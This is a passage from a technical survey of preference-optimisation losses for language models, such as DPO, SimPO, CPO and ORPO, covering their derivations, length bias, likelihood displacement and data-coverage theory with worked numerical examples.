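The scores can pick out a mistake. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues took a correct solution to a wage problem and replaced the multiplier 1.2 with 2.2. The log-ratio gave the wrong digit a low score and hardly changed for most other tokens. But scores can also reflect a general preference for some tokens. In Liu and colleagues' DPO models, the probability of the token that ends a response had fallen most on average, and a smaller β lowered it further and generally led to longer responses. A low score for this token may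 therefore reflect a learned preference for longer responses more than a mistake about where to stop.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives another reason for caution. When the reward comes from a language model's own probabilities, how training on one comparison changes the reward of another response depends partly on which exact tokens they share. Training on a good answer may therefore do little to raise the reward of a similar answer in different words.

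Training on log-probabilities without a reference also gives every token a score, but the score depends partly on how common the token is, so a rare name scores badly even when it is correct. SimPO, which uses the average log-probability per token, has the same problem. Dividing by the starting checkpoint's probabilities removes much of this effect. The wage example suggests that the resulting scores can be useful even though the loss did not train them, since supervised fine-tuning has no reference model either. However, Li and colleagues had to find a suitable checkpoint by experiment. One from about halfway through training worked best, while an earlier one made the rewards too variable and a later one was too similar to the final model to provide much signal.

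## Preference losses with and without a reference model

An optimal policy implies a reward, so we can merge RLHF's reward modelling and reinforcement learning into one step. We adjust the policy until the reward it implies predicts the labellers' choices. DPO does this with a reference model, while CPO, SimPO and ORPO do something similar without one. Only some of the terms in these losses follow from a reward objective, even though the losses look alike.

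### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the reward that a tilted reference implies:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

When they substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model, the last term cancels, so nobody has to compute Z(x):

p(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

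The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons. Minimising it is like fitting a reward model, except that we adjust the language model itself. Training needs no separate reward model and generates no new responses.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the other response −40. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training changes the log-probabilities to −55 and −45, the log-ratios become 5 and −5. Their difference times β is 1, so the predicted probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31, even though the policy still gives the other response a higher probability than the preferred one.

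Each training step moves the policy in the direction

β · σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) · (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)),

where r̂_w and r̂_l are the log-ratio rewards of the two responses. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) is a weight between 0 and 1. In the example it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27, and it approaches zero once the policy's implied reward strongly favours the preferred response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make a language model degenerate. The corresponding loss is −(r̂_w − r̂_l), which has no minimum, so training would keep pushing the two probabilities apart.

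They also prove that the substitution does not exclude any reward, because every reward equals the log-ratio reward of some policy plus a function of the prompt. DPO would therefore recover the tilted reference for the true reward if it had unlimited data covering all responses and the labellers followed the Bradley-Terry model.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of responses sampled from the reference model. If the pairs in a public dataset came from a model that is not available, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the model that produced the pairs.

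### The same derivation with an entropy bonus

Liu and colleagues, in their study of DPO's reference policy, and Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, repeat the derivation for a policy that maximises E[r(x,y)] + β·H(π). The implied reward is then β log π(y|x) + β log Z(x). Z(x) cancels as before, and the loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)).

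We can call this the bare loss, since it is the DPO loss with π_ref deleted. Both papers also carry over the proof that every reward has a matching policy. The proof works only if Z(x) is finite, so if rewards are bounded, response length must have some limit.

In the example with log-probabilities of −60 and −40, the expression inside σ starts at −2 under the bare loss instead of 0. The loss is 2.13 and the weight 0.88, so the first training steps on this pair are stronger than under DPO. If 73% of labellers prefer the first response, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives it a log-probability 10 nats below the second's, which takes a change of 10 nats. The bare loss is lowest when it is 10 nats above, which takes a change of 30. The additional 20 nats undo the starting model's preference for the second response, which may be well founded or may only reflect that response's shorter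 length.

When labellers favour longer answers, minimising the bare loss raises the probability of long sequences until it exceeds that of short ones. Liu and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model with DPO and with the bare loss, using the best β they found for each. Responses grew from 205 tokens to 359 with DPO and to 745 with the bare loss.

The best β was 0.01 for DPO but 100 for the loss without a reference model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy weight helps prevent degeneration. A β of 100 also makes the loss depend on little more than which response is more probable. When the preferred response's log-probability is only 0.1 nats higher, the predicted probability of the preference is already 0.99995, so a pair stops affecting training almost as soon as the preferred response becomes the more probable one.

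Liu and colleagues also tried a prior that falls between these two. They used β log p(x|y) as the reward, which measures how well we could guess the prompt from the response. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x|y) = log π(y|x) − log p(y) + log p(x),

where p(y) is the probability of the response as a piece of text without any prompt. The last term is the same for both responses, so the loss is DPO with p(y) as the reference. This prior makes gibberish unlikely but contains no information about which answers suit which question. Responses averaged 389 tokens, close to the figure for DPO, so a prior over text in general was enough to prevent most of the extra length.

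### Which uniform prior cancels

A uniform reference disappears from the DPO loss only if it gives both responses the same probability, as the response-uniform prior does. A token-uniform prior gives a response of |y| tokens a probability of V^(−|y|), where V is the size of the vocabulary. With this prior as the reference, the expression inside σ is

β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) + β(|y_w| − |y_l|)·log V.

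The last term can outweigh the other two. With V = 32,000, log V is 10.4. Suppose β = 0.1, the preferred response has 120 tokens, the other has 100, and the policy gives both an average of −0.5 nats per token. The first two terms add up to −1, and the length term is 20.7. The bare loss for this pair is 1.31, so training raises the probability of the longer response. With the token-uniform prior, the loss is practically zero and the pair has almost no effect on training. If the labeller had chosen the shorter response instead, the bare loss would be 0.31 and the token-uniform loss 19.7.

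Deleting the reference from DPO therefore amounts to choosing the response-uniform prior, with the bias towards long responses that this prior brings.

### CPO and the likelihood term

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) combines a preference loss that has no reference model with supervised fine-tuning. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues developed it in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) to improve ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. They doubted that training ALMA further on human translations would help, because those translations were often not the best available. For translations into English, one automatic evaluator scored ALMA's version above the human one 73% of the time, and another did so 60%.

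They therefore collected three translations of each sentence, from a human, GPT-4 and ALMA. The translation with the highest average score from the two evaluators became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response, so even the rejected translation was often good.

Xu and colleagues replaced the reference with a uniform prior to save the memory and time that DPO needs for a second model. To justify this, they proved that if the reference is an ideal policy that generates exactly the preferred responses, the DPO loss plus a constant is never higher than the loss with the uniform prior.

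The theorem gives little support to the method. Its proof assumes that the ideal policy gives the preferred response a probability of 1, so the other response has a probability of 0, and both the DPO loss and the constant are infinite. We can avoid the infinities by letting the second probability shrink towards 0. The DPO loss plus the constant then approaches −z, where z is the expression inside σ in the bare loss, and the theorem reduces to −z ≤ −log σ(z), which is true for every z. But −z has no minimum, and its gradient is the unweighted one that can make a model degenerate. The derivation from an entropy bonus is a better justification for the bare loss.

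Xu and colleagues also require the policy to stay close to the ideal policy, as measured by the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the trained one. Under the assumption that the ideal policy always gives the preferred response, this divergence is −log π(y_w|x), the usual supervised fine-tuning loss. The complete CPO loss is

−log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)) − log π(y_w|x).

The likelihood term anchors the policy to the preferred responses instead of to a reference model, and it is the stronger of the two terms. Raising log π(y_w|x) by one nat lowers the likelihood term by 1 but the preference term by at most β. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) considered values of β from 0.01 to 0.1 when they compared CPO with other methods in *SimPO*. In this range, the loss pushes the preferred response up more than ten times as strongly as it pushes the other down. CPO therefore behaves much like supervised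 fine-tuning on the better response, with a mild penalty on the worse one.

### SimPO and length normalisation

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) has no likelihood term. Meng and colleagues instead divide each log-probability in the bare loss by the number of tokens and subtract a target margin γ:

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ).

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes precedents for both changes. RRHF, which ranks several responses at once, used the average log-probability per token. SLiC-HF used a margin δ in the loss max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)), which is zero once the preferred response's log-probability is higher by at least δ. Both methods also had a likelihood term. SimPO's loss never reaches zero. It is still 0.69 when the difference in scores equals γ, so training continues to widen the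 gap.

Length normalisation removes the disadvantage that the bare loss gives long responses. Two answers of 20 and 60 tokens that both average −0.5 nats per token have total log-probabilities of −10 and −30. If labellers prefer the longer answer, training with the bare loss has to make up a 20-nat difference unrelated to quality. Meng and colleagues argue that making up this difference inflates the probabilities of long sequences in general, and their models trained without normalisation generated long, repetitive text.

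DPO partly corrects for length without explicit normalisation, because it uses a log-ratio. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The starting model's correlation was similar to SimPO's.

Normalisation also changes the meaning of β. The recommended values for SimPO are 2.0 to 2.5, far above the 0.01 to 0.1 common in DPO, but SimPO divides β by the response length. For a 250-token response, β = 2.5 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.01, the same factor as DPO with β = 0.01.

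SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability. Meng and colleagues' second reason for this choice is that the average matches the quantity that guides generation, while DPO's log-ratio does not. Among the training pairs that DPO's implied reward ranked correctly, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

But the average is only loosely related to what a model generates, because when a model samples one token at a time, the probability of a response depends on its total log-probability. A 10-token answer averaging −1 nat per token has a total of −10, while a 100-token answer averaging −0.5 has a total of −50. SimPO gives the second answer the higher score, although sampling would produce the first e⁴⁰ times as often. The average is more relevant to beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and often ranks them by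 average log-probability. Meng and colleagues used sampling and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, in their main evaluations.

### How much of the derivation survives

Çağatan and Akgün interpret SimPO as maximum entropy reinforcement learning with two additions, length normalisation and the margin. They stress that these are practical modifications, "not consequences" of the derivation. They describe length normalisation as scaling the entropy weight with the length of the response. To see how far this description works, we can put the scaling into the objective from the start and maximise

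E[r(x,y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x)],

with the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x,y) = λ + (β/|y|)(1 + log π(y|x)),

where λ is the multiplier for the constraint. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we take the difference between two rewards, as β log Z(x) did before. That difference is

(β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) + β/|y_w| − β/|y_l|.

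The first two terms are SimPO's, and the last two are left over. In the ordinary derivation, each leftover term would be β and they would cancel. Here they cancel only if the responses are equally long, but the remainder is tiny unless one response is very short. With β = 2.5, it is 0.004 for lengths of 200 and 300 tokens, but 0.49 for lengths of 5 and 200, which is as large as some of the margins SimPO uses. Apart from such cases, SimPO without its margin is very nearly the loss that this modified objective implies.

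The modified objective, however, has a different prior. When all rewards are equal, log π(y|x) falls by a fixed amount for each additional token. There are V^n strings of n tokens, so this amount must be about log V for the probabilities to add up to one. Length normalisation therefore replaces the response-uniform prior with one close to token-uniform, which is consistent with how it discourages long outputs.

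Neither prior favours fluent text, so the reward has to do so. Suppose a good policy gives coherent responses an average of −0.5 nats per token. Random strings are so numerous that a typical one must average no more than −log V = −10.4 nats per token, or their probabilities would add up to more than one. With β = 2.5, the formula for the reward then requires a gap of about

2.5 × (10.4 − 0.5) ≈ 25

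between coherent text and gibberish. Thanks to the normalisation, this gap does not grow with the length of the response, but it is still enormous. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller would choose the gibberish about once in 70 billion comparisons. SimPO's recommended margins, by comparison, are between 0.5 and 1.5.

If the reward for coherent text were only 5 higher than for gibberish, coherent text would have an average log-probability of about −8.4 per token at the optimum, 2 nats above gibberish. The optimal policy would still almost never write a coherent sentence, because random strings so vastly outnumber coherent ones. Models trained with SimPO do write coherent sentences, so their success cannot come from reaching the optimum for a reward difference of the size that can be learned from comparisons.

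When the loss has no reference model, the limit on how much the model changes must come from its starting point and the amount of training. Meng and colleagues attribute the small changes they observed to a low learning rate, a varied set of prompts and language models' general robustness to forgetting. They trained for one pass through the data with learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that without a reference, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. The derivation explains the form of the loss but not why minimising it produces a good model.

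### The reference as a margin

Rearranging the DPO loss gives another view of what SimPO leaves out. The expression inside σ is

β log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The first term also appears in the loss without a reference model. The second is fixed for each pair, so it acts as a margin that varies between pairs, while SimPO subtracts the same γ for all of them. If the reference model gives the preferred response the higher probability, DPO's margin is positive and the policy has to favour that response even more. If the reference gives the other response the higher probability, the margin is negative, and the loss can be low even when the policy gives the preferred response the lower probability.

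The table compares DPO and SimPO on pairs of 25-token responses. DPO uses β = 0.1, and SimPO uses β = 2.5 and γ = 1. With these values, both losses multiply the difference in total log-probability by 0.1. "Lead" is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the other.

| Lead before training | DPO margin | SimPO margin | First weight, DPO | First weight, SimPO | Lead needed for a loss of 0.31, DPO | Lead needed for a loss of 0.31, SimPO |
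|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 10 | 20 |
| −10 | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 20 |

DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start and needs the preferred response's log-probability lead over the rejected one to grow by the same 10 nats in each. SimPO needs the same final lead in each pair, so it puts most weight on pairs where the starting model ranks the rejected response higher. This is useful if the model's ranking is wrong, but it also concentrates training on mislabelled pairs.

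Since DPO's margin is fixed for each pair, developers can compute it before training and then remove the reference model from memory. This weakens the efficiency argument that motivated CPO. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO used about 20% less running time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation, but they note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if developers ran the reference model's calculations separately from the rest of training.

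SimPO's constant margin also means that the probabilities of the two possible choices don't add up to one. In DPO they do, because the margin would change sign if the labeller had chosen the other response. SimPO subtracts γ whichever response wins. With γ = 1 and two responses with equal scores, the formula gives each a 27% chance of being preferred. We could assign the remaining 46% to ties, but the data contain only wins and losses.

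The term γ therefore exaggerates preferences. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer one response, so the true difference in reward is 1. Averaged over these labellers, the loss with γ = 1 is lowest when the difference in scores is 1.65, which corresponds to a preference of 84%. If labellers are evenly split, the loss is still lowest at a difference of zero. Like a small β in RLHF, this exaggeration helps only if disagreement between labellers is mostly noise.

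Meng and colleagues point out that statisticians call such a margin a home advantage, after the Bradley-Terry model's use in sport. The analogy is loose because we know which team is at home before the match, whereas SimPO gives the advantage to whichever response lost.

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) reject this interpretation because adding a constant margin to DPO did not improve it in their experiments. They propose treating γ as a reference policy. DPO with length normalisation has the same loss as SimPO when its reference is a policy π_γ whose average log-probability per token is higher for the preferred response than for the other by exactly γ/β in every pair.

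Such a policy can exist if each prompt has only one pair, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which compared the best and worst of five responses. It cannot exist if the data include a ranking of three responses to the same prompt. If the first exceeds the second by γ/β and the second exceeds the third by γ/β, then the first exceeds the third by 2γ/β instead of the required γ/β. π_γ is also defined by the labels, so it adds no knowledge of language. A constant margin therefore cannot replace a pretrained reference, which contributes information that the comparisons do not contain.

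The same idea does lead to a useful compromise. Zhao and colleagues multiply π_ref raised to the power α by π_γ raised to the power 1 − α, which gives the margin

α·β·(difference in average log-probability under π_ref) + (1 − α)·γ.

Setting α = 0 gives SimPO, and setting α = 1 gives length-normalised DPO. In the reported tests, a value in between worked better than either, which suggests that the reference model still helped.

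Çağatan and Akgün lean towards the opposite view. They tracked log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) while training a small model, Pythia 1B, with DPO. The batch average stayed within a narrow range, and they suggest that when training on a fixed dataset, the reference may mainly provide a bounded margin. But batch averages don't show how the margin varies between pairs, and that variation is what distinguishes DPO's margin from a constant. DPO's margin can also be negative, while γ is always positive. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on chat data, the margin was negative for most held-out pairs, because the two starting models gave the preferred response the higher probability in only about 44% of them. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that a fixed margin cannot adapt to the difficulty of each pair.

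### ORPO and the odds ratio

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a penalty for rejected responses to supervised fine-tuning, so that a pretrained model can learn to follow instructions and preferences in a single stage. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) added the penalty because, when they trained a small model, OPT-350M, only on the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose as well. The two kinds of response have much in common, and the usual loss raises the probability of the demonstrated tokens without separately penalizing the rejected ones.

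ORPO starts from the same average as SimPO and turns it back into a probability:

P(y|x) = exp((1/|y|) log π(y|x)), odds(y|x) = P(y|x)/(1 − P(y|x)).

Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k to mean that the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to. This is true only for one-token responses. P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a 100-token response with P = 0.6 has odds of 1.5, but the model generates it with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²².

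The ORPO loss is

L = L_SFT + λ·L_OR, with L_OR = −log σ(log(odds(y_w|x)/odds(y_l|x))).

L_SFT is the supervised loss on the preferred response, −log P(y_w|x), and λ is now a weight that the developer chooses. If P is 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the other, their odds are 1.5 and 1, so L_OR is −log(1.5/2.5) = 0.51.

To find the gradient, note that log odds = log P − log(1 − P). When log P rises by a small amount, log odds rises by 1/(1 − P) times that amount. Reducing L_OR therefore moves the policy in the direction

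δ · [∇ log P(y_w|x)/(1 − P(y_w|x)) − ∇ log P(y_l|x)/(1 − P(y_l|x))],

where δ = 1/(1 + odds(y_w|x)/odds(y_l|x)). The weight δ plays the same part as the weight in DPO and shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. The other factors, 1/(1 − P), grow with P, from 1.1 when P = 0.1 to 10 when P = 0.9. Hong and colleagues write that they amplify the gradient when the probability is low, but the formula implies the reverse.

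In the example, δ is 0.4 and the two factors are 2.5 and 2, so L_OR pushes log P up with strength 1.0 for the preferred response and down with strength 0.8 for the other. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for the smaller Phi-2. With λ = 0.1, these strengths become 0.1 and 0.08, while the supervised loss pushes the preferred response up with strength 1, so most of the training signal comes from imitating the preferred data, as with CPO.

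The odds-ratio term is closer to SimPO than it looks. Zhao and colleagues show that when the preferred response has the higher average, L_OR is at most

−log σ((log P(y_w|x) − log P(y_l|x))/(1 − P(y_l|x))),

and that the bound is tight when the two averages are close. This is SimPO's loss without the margin, and with 1/(1 − P(y_l|x)) in place of β. For text that averages −0.5 nats per token, P is 0.61 and the factor is 2.5, the upper end of the range that Meng and colleagues recommend for β. The main difference between the two methods is therefore the supervised term, which ORPO has and SimPO lacks.

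Hong and colleagues do not derive ORPO from a regularised reward objective. One does exist for the odds-ratio term alone. For responses of one token, it is

E[r(x,y)] + Σ h(π(y|x)), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

where the sum runs over all responses. The function h is the entropy of a choice between generating a response and not generating it. Its derivative is minus the log-odds, so at the optimum the reward equals the log-odds plus a constant, and substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives L_OR. The construction also works for longer responses, because log odds still rises with π(y|x), although the regulariser no longer has such a simple form. It treats all responses of the same length alike, so it contains no more knowledge of language than an entropy bonus does.

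Adding the supervised term breaks this correspondence. Suppose two responses have equal rewards, but one appears in the data as the preferred response ten times as often as the other. The supervised term makes the more frequent response more probable. With enough data, DPO's optimum depends on each response's win rate against the other, not on how often it appears. An objective made up only of the reward and a fixed regulariser therefore cannot have ORPO's policy as its solution for every dataset. It would also have to include the distribution of preferred responses, and no such objective for the complete ORPO loss appears to be known.

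## What the losses leave undetermined

A preference dataset usually contains one pair of responses for each prompt, but a language model divides its probability among very many responses. The DPO loss and the bare loss depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. For a given ratio, each loss has the same value whether the pair has nearly all of the probability or almost none, so neither determines the pair's total probability or how the rest is divided among other responses. This is true of DPO even though it uses a reference model.

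### Three responses and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: y_w, y_l and a third, z, that no labeller has seen. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.14, 0.56 and 0.30, so y_w is a quarter as likely as y_l. Suppose also that 75% of labellers prefer y_w to y_l, which corresponds to a reward difference of log 3 under the Bradley-Terry model. Let β = 1.

The DPO loss is lowest when π(y_w)/π(y_l) is 3 times the same ratio under the reference model, which makes it 0.75. The bare loss is lowest when π(y_w)/π(y_l) is 3. Many policies have each of these ratios, and the table shows two for each loss.

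| y_w | y_l | z | Loss that this policy minimises | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | DPO | 0.09 |
| 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.993 | DPO | 1.16 |
| 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.30 | Bare | 0.49 |
| 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.992 | Bare | 1.16 |

The first two policies are both tilted references, but they correspond to different rewards for z. The first is optimal if z's reward is 0.34 higher than y_l's, and the second if it is 6.14 higher. The data contain no comparison with z, so the DPO loss is the same for both policies, even if z is gibberish.

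An explicit KL penalty would favour the first policy. RLHF estimates this penalty on responses the policy generates, and the second policy generates z 99% of the time. If the reference gave z a probability of one in a million instead of 0.30, the second policy's KL divergence would be almost 14 nats, but its DPO loss would be just as low.

SimPO leaves the same freedom because each pair sets only one difference in average log-probability. More comparisons would help, but linking k responses takes at least k − 1 of them, and the number of possible text responses is astronomically large.

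With only one label per pair, even the ratio has no best value, because a larger ratio always gives a lower loss. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the DPO loss can approach its minimum just by sending the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. For example, with β = 1, if training cuts the preferred response's probability to a tenth of its initial value and the rejected response's to a thousandth, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.01.

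### Likelihood displacement

Training often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the dispreferred responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss decreases.

To see how this can happen, write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). A small training step on one pair moves the model's weights in the direction g_w − g_l. The two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

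g_w·(g_w − g_l) for the preferred response, and

g_l·(g_w − g_l) for the rejected response.

The first change minus the second is ‖g_w − g_l‖², so the preferred response gains relative to the rejected one unless the two gradients are equal. But it can still lose probability. If the gradients point in the same direction and have lengths 1 and 2, the changes are −1 and −2. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same updates and states a similar guarantee for the probabilities themselves, but that guarantee can fail. If the preferred response in this example starts at 0.9 and the rejected one at 0.1, their probabilities fall in proportion to 0.9 and 0.2, so the preferred response loses more.

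The reference model affects the size of the step but not its direction, so a single pair can cause displacement under the bare loss as well as under DPO. SimPO divides each response's gradient by the response's length, which changes the relative weight of the two gradients but does not rule out displacement.

Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make the preferred response less likely even when training on a single prompt with one-word answers. They trained three models this way, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. At its lowest point, the preferred word's probability had fallen by between 0.21 and 0.96, averaged over ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

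We can see why the opposite answer can gain in a simplified model. Suppose a word's score is the prompt's number times the word's own number, which is −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". Training raises the score of "No" relative to "Never" by increasing the prompt's number. This lowers the score of "No", lowers that of "Never" twice as much, and raises that of "Yes". Real models use vectors instead of single numbers, and Razin and colleagues prove that words gain most when their vectors align best with the difference between the two answers' vectors.

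For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations. The score compares the overlap between the two responses with the preferred response's overlap with itself. They then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-rated responses. Training on high-scoring pairs made the preferred responses less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

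Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and used DPO to train models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The reference in DPO is normally the model before this training, so a reference that refused most of these prompts did not prevent the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rates instead.

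Very similar pairs are common in public data. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found an UltraFeedback pair whose preferred and rejected answers are both "Female." When they trained Llama 3-8B with DPO, displacement also occurred on held-out pairs. Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number slightly below 1, which raises the preferred response's probability, but the model ranks fewer pairs correctly.

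In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M on dialogue comparisons and measured the average changes in log-probability. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90, rejected responses by 26.35 and unrelated responses by 27.55, while raising that of the model's most likely output by 5.85. A fall of 11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. Yet the gap between preferred and rejected responses widened by 14.45, so judging by the loss alone, training would seem to be going well.

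Their remedy pushes a rejected response down less once its tokens are already improbable. With this change, preferred responses rose by 1.17 and unrelated ones fell by only 1.42. DPO's fall was as large as it was partly because of long training. Mouiche and Bahi made five or six passes through the data in batches of four, whereas Meng and colleagues found that one pass in batches of 128 generally worked best for all the methods they compared.

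These displacement experiments used DPO and other losses that include a reference model. Razin and colleagues extend their theory to CPO and SimPO but leave ORPO for future work. There is also some direct evidence of displacement with SimPO. Meng and colleagues found that a larger target margin lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses, and Çağatan and Akgün saw it fall extremely when they trained a small model with too high a learning rate.

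### When a falling probability is good

If both responses in a pair are mediocre, a good policy should make both less likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can do this when responses share features. Suppose a long, a medium and a short answer start with equal probabilities, and each reduction in length adds 1 to the reward. After training only on comparisons of the long and medium answers, a model whose rewards are linear in length can assign the short answer the highest reward. With β = 1, the probabilities of the long and medium answers then fall from 1/3 to 0.09 and 0.24, and that of the short answer rises to 0.67.

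Song and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and data comparing only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses on average and raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. When they removed the shared features, so that learning about one response gave no information about another, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but regardless of their quality.

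What happens to z therefore depends on how the network generalises, which the loss does not control. In a small example, Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely response. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but it also made the omitted response more likely.

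### How much the data must cover

Song and colleagues express this problem as a condition on the data. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference model, and define global coverage as a limit C on the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every response and every possible policy π. If DPO's implied reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, the objective value of DPO's policy is below the best possible value by at most a constant times C√ε.

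The condition is extremely hard to satisfy if we take it literally. A policy could put all its probability on the reference's least likely response, so C must be at least one divided by that response's probability. For strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this is at least about 10⁹⁴. Shared features make the condition much easier to satisfy, since the data then have to cover the features but not every response.

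Without global coverage, DPO can fail even when its implied reward has only a small error on the responses the reference produces. Suppose the reference gives two responses probability 1/2 each and a third probability 0, and the first two have equal rewards. With β = 1, the optimal policy is the reference itself. If DPO's implied reward is 0.1 too low for each of the first two, their probabilities fall to about 0.45 each, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is then infinite. With a real language model as the reference, the divergence would normally be finite but could still be large.

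RLHF needs less coverage because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. Suppose the learned reward always lies between −R and R. The reference has zero divergence from itself, and the optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective. It can gain at most 2R in reward, so β times its divergence is at most 2R, which gives

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

The data then need to cover only policies within this distance of the reference. The proof assumes that training finds the optimum, and the limit is loose when β is small. For example, it is 100 nats when R = 5 and β = 0.1. So the theorem gives a reason to expect online RLHF to be safer than DPO, but it does not show that RLHF is safe at the settings developers commonly use.

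Song and colleagues also tested the missing penalty with HyPO, a method that keeps the DPO loss on the comparisons and adds a KL penalty on unlabelled responses from the current policy. In a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the final divergence was 44.9 nats with DPO and 27.1 with HyPO, which also produced better summaries. This supports the argument from the three-response example, because both methods used the same reference model and only HyPO penalised divergence from it on the policy's own responses.

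Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization. They add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. If a policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference, that response adds only 0.16 to the KL divergence but 100,000 to the χ² divergence.

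χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). Its guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of one good policy, rather than those of every possible policy. But the loss still gives only one equation for each pair. In the three-response example, probabilities of about 0.004, 0.006 and 0.990 minimise the loss, so the new penalty alone does not constrain z's probability. The data or a further limit on the policy must do that.

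Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce χPO's results. They give no details of the attempt, and they also failed to reproduce DPO's published results on a dialogue dataset, so the problem may be the experimental set-up. For now, the theory is a stronger reason to be interested in χPO than the experiments.

### Starting weights and small steps

Models trained with these losses usually remain fluent, so something must keep the probabilities of most unseen responses from changing much. Much of this stability comes from the starting weights. Suppose each of the three responses has a separate score and training starts from the reference probabilities of 0.14 for y_w, 0.56 for y_l and 0.30 for z. Gradient descent on either the DPO loss or the bare loss raises the score of y_w, lowers that of y_l by the same amount and leaves z's score unchanged. DPO stops at probabilities of 0.28,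 0.37 and 0.35, and the bare loss at 0.51, 0.17 and 0.32.

Of all the policies that minimise each loss, training finds one in which z is still close to its starting probability. The starting point therefore acts as an implicit prior, even if the loss has no reference model. In a real network, responses share weights, so a step on one pair can also change the probability of z. How close z stays to its starting probability then depends on how far the weights move.

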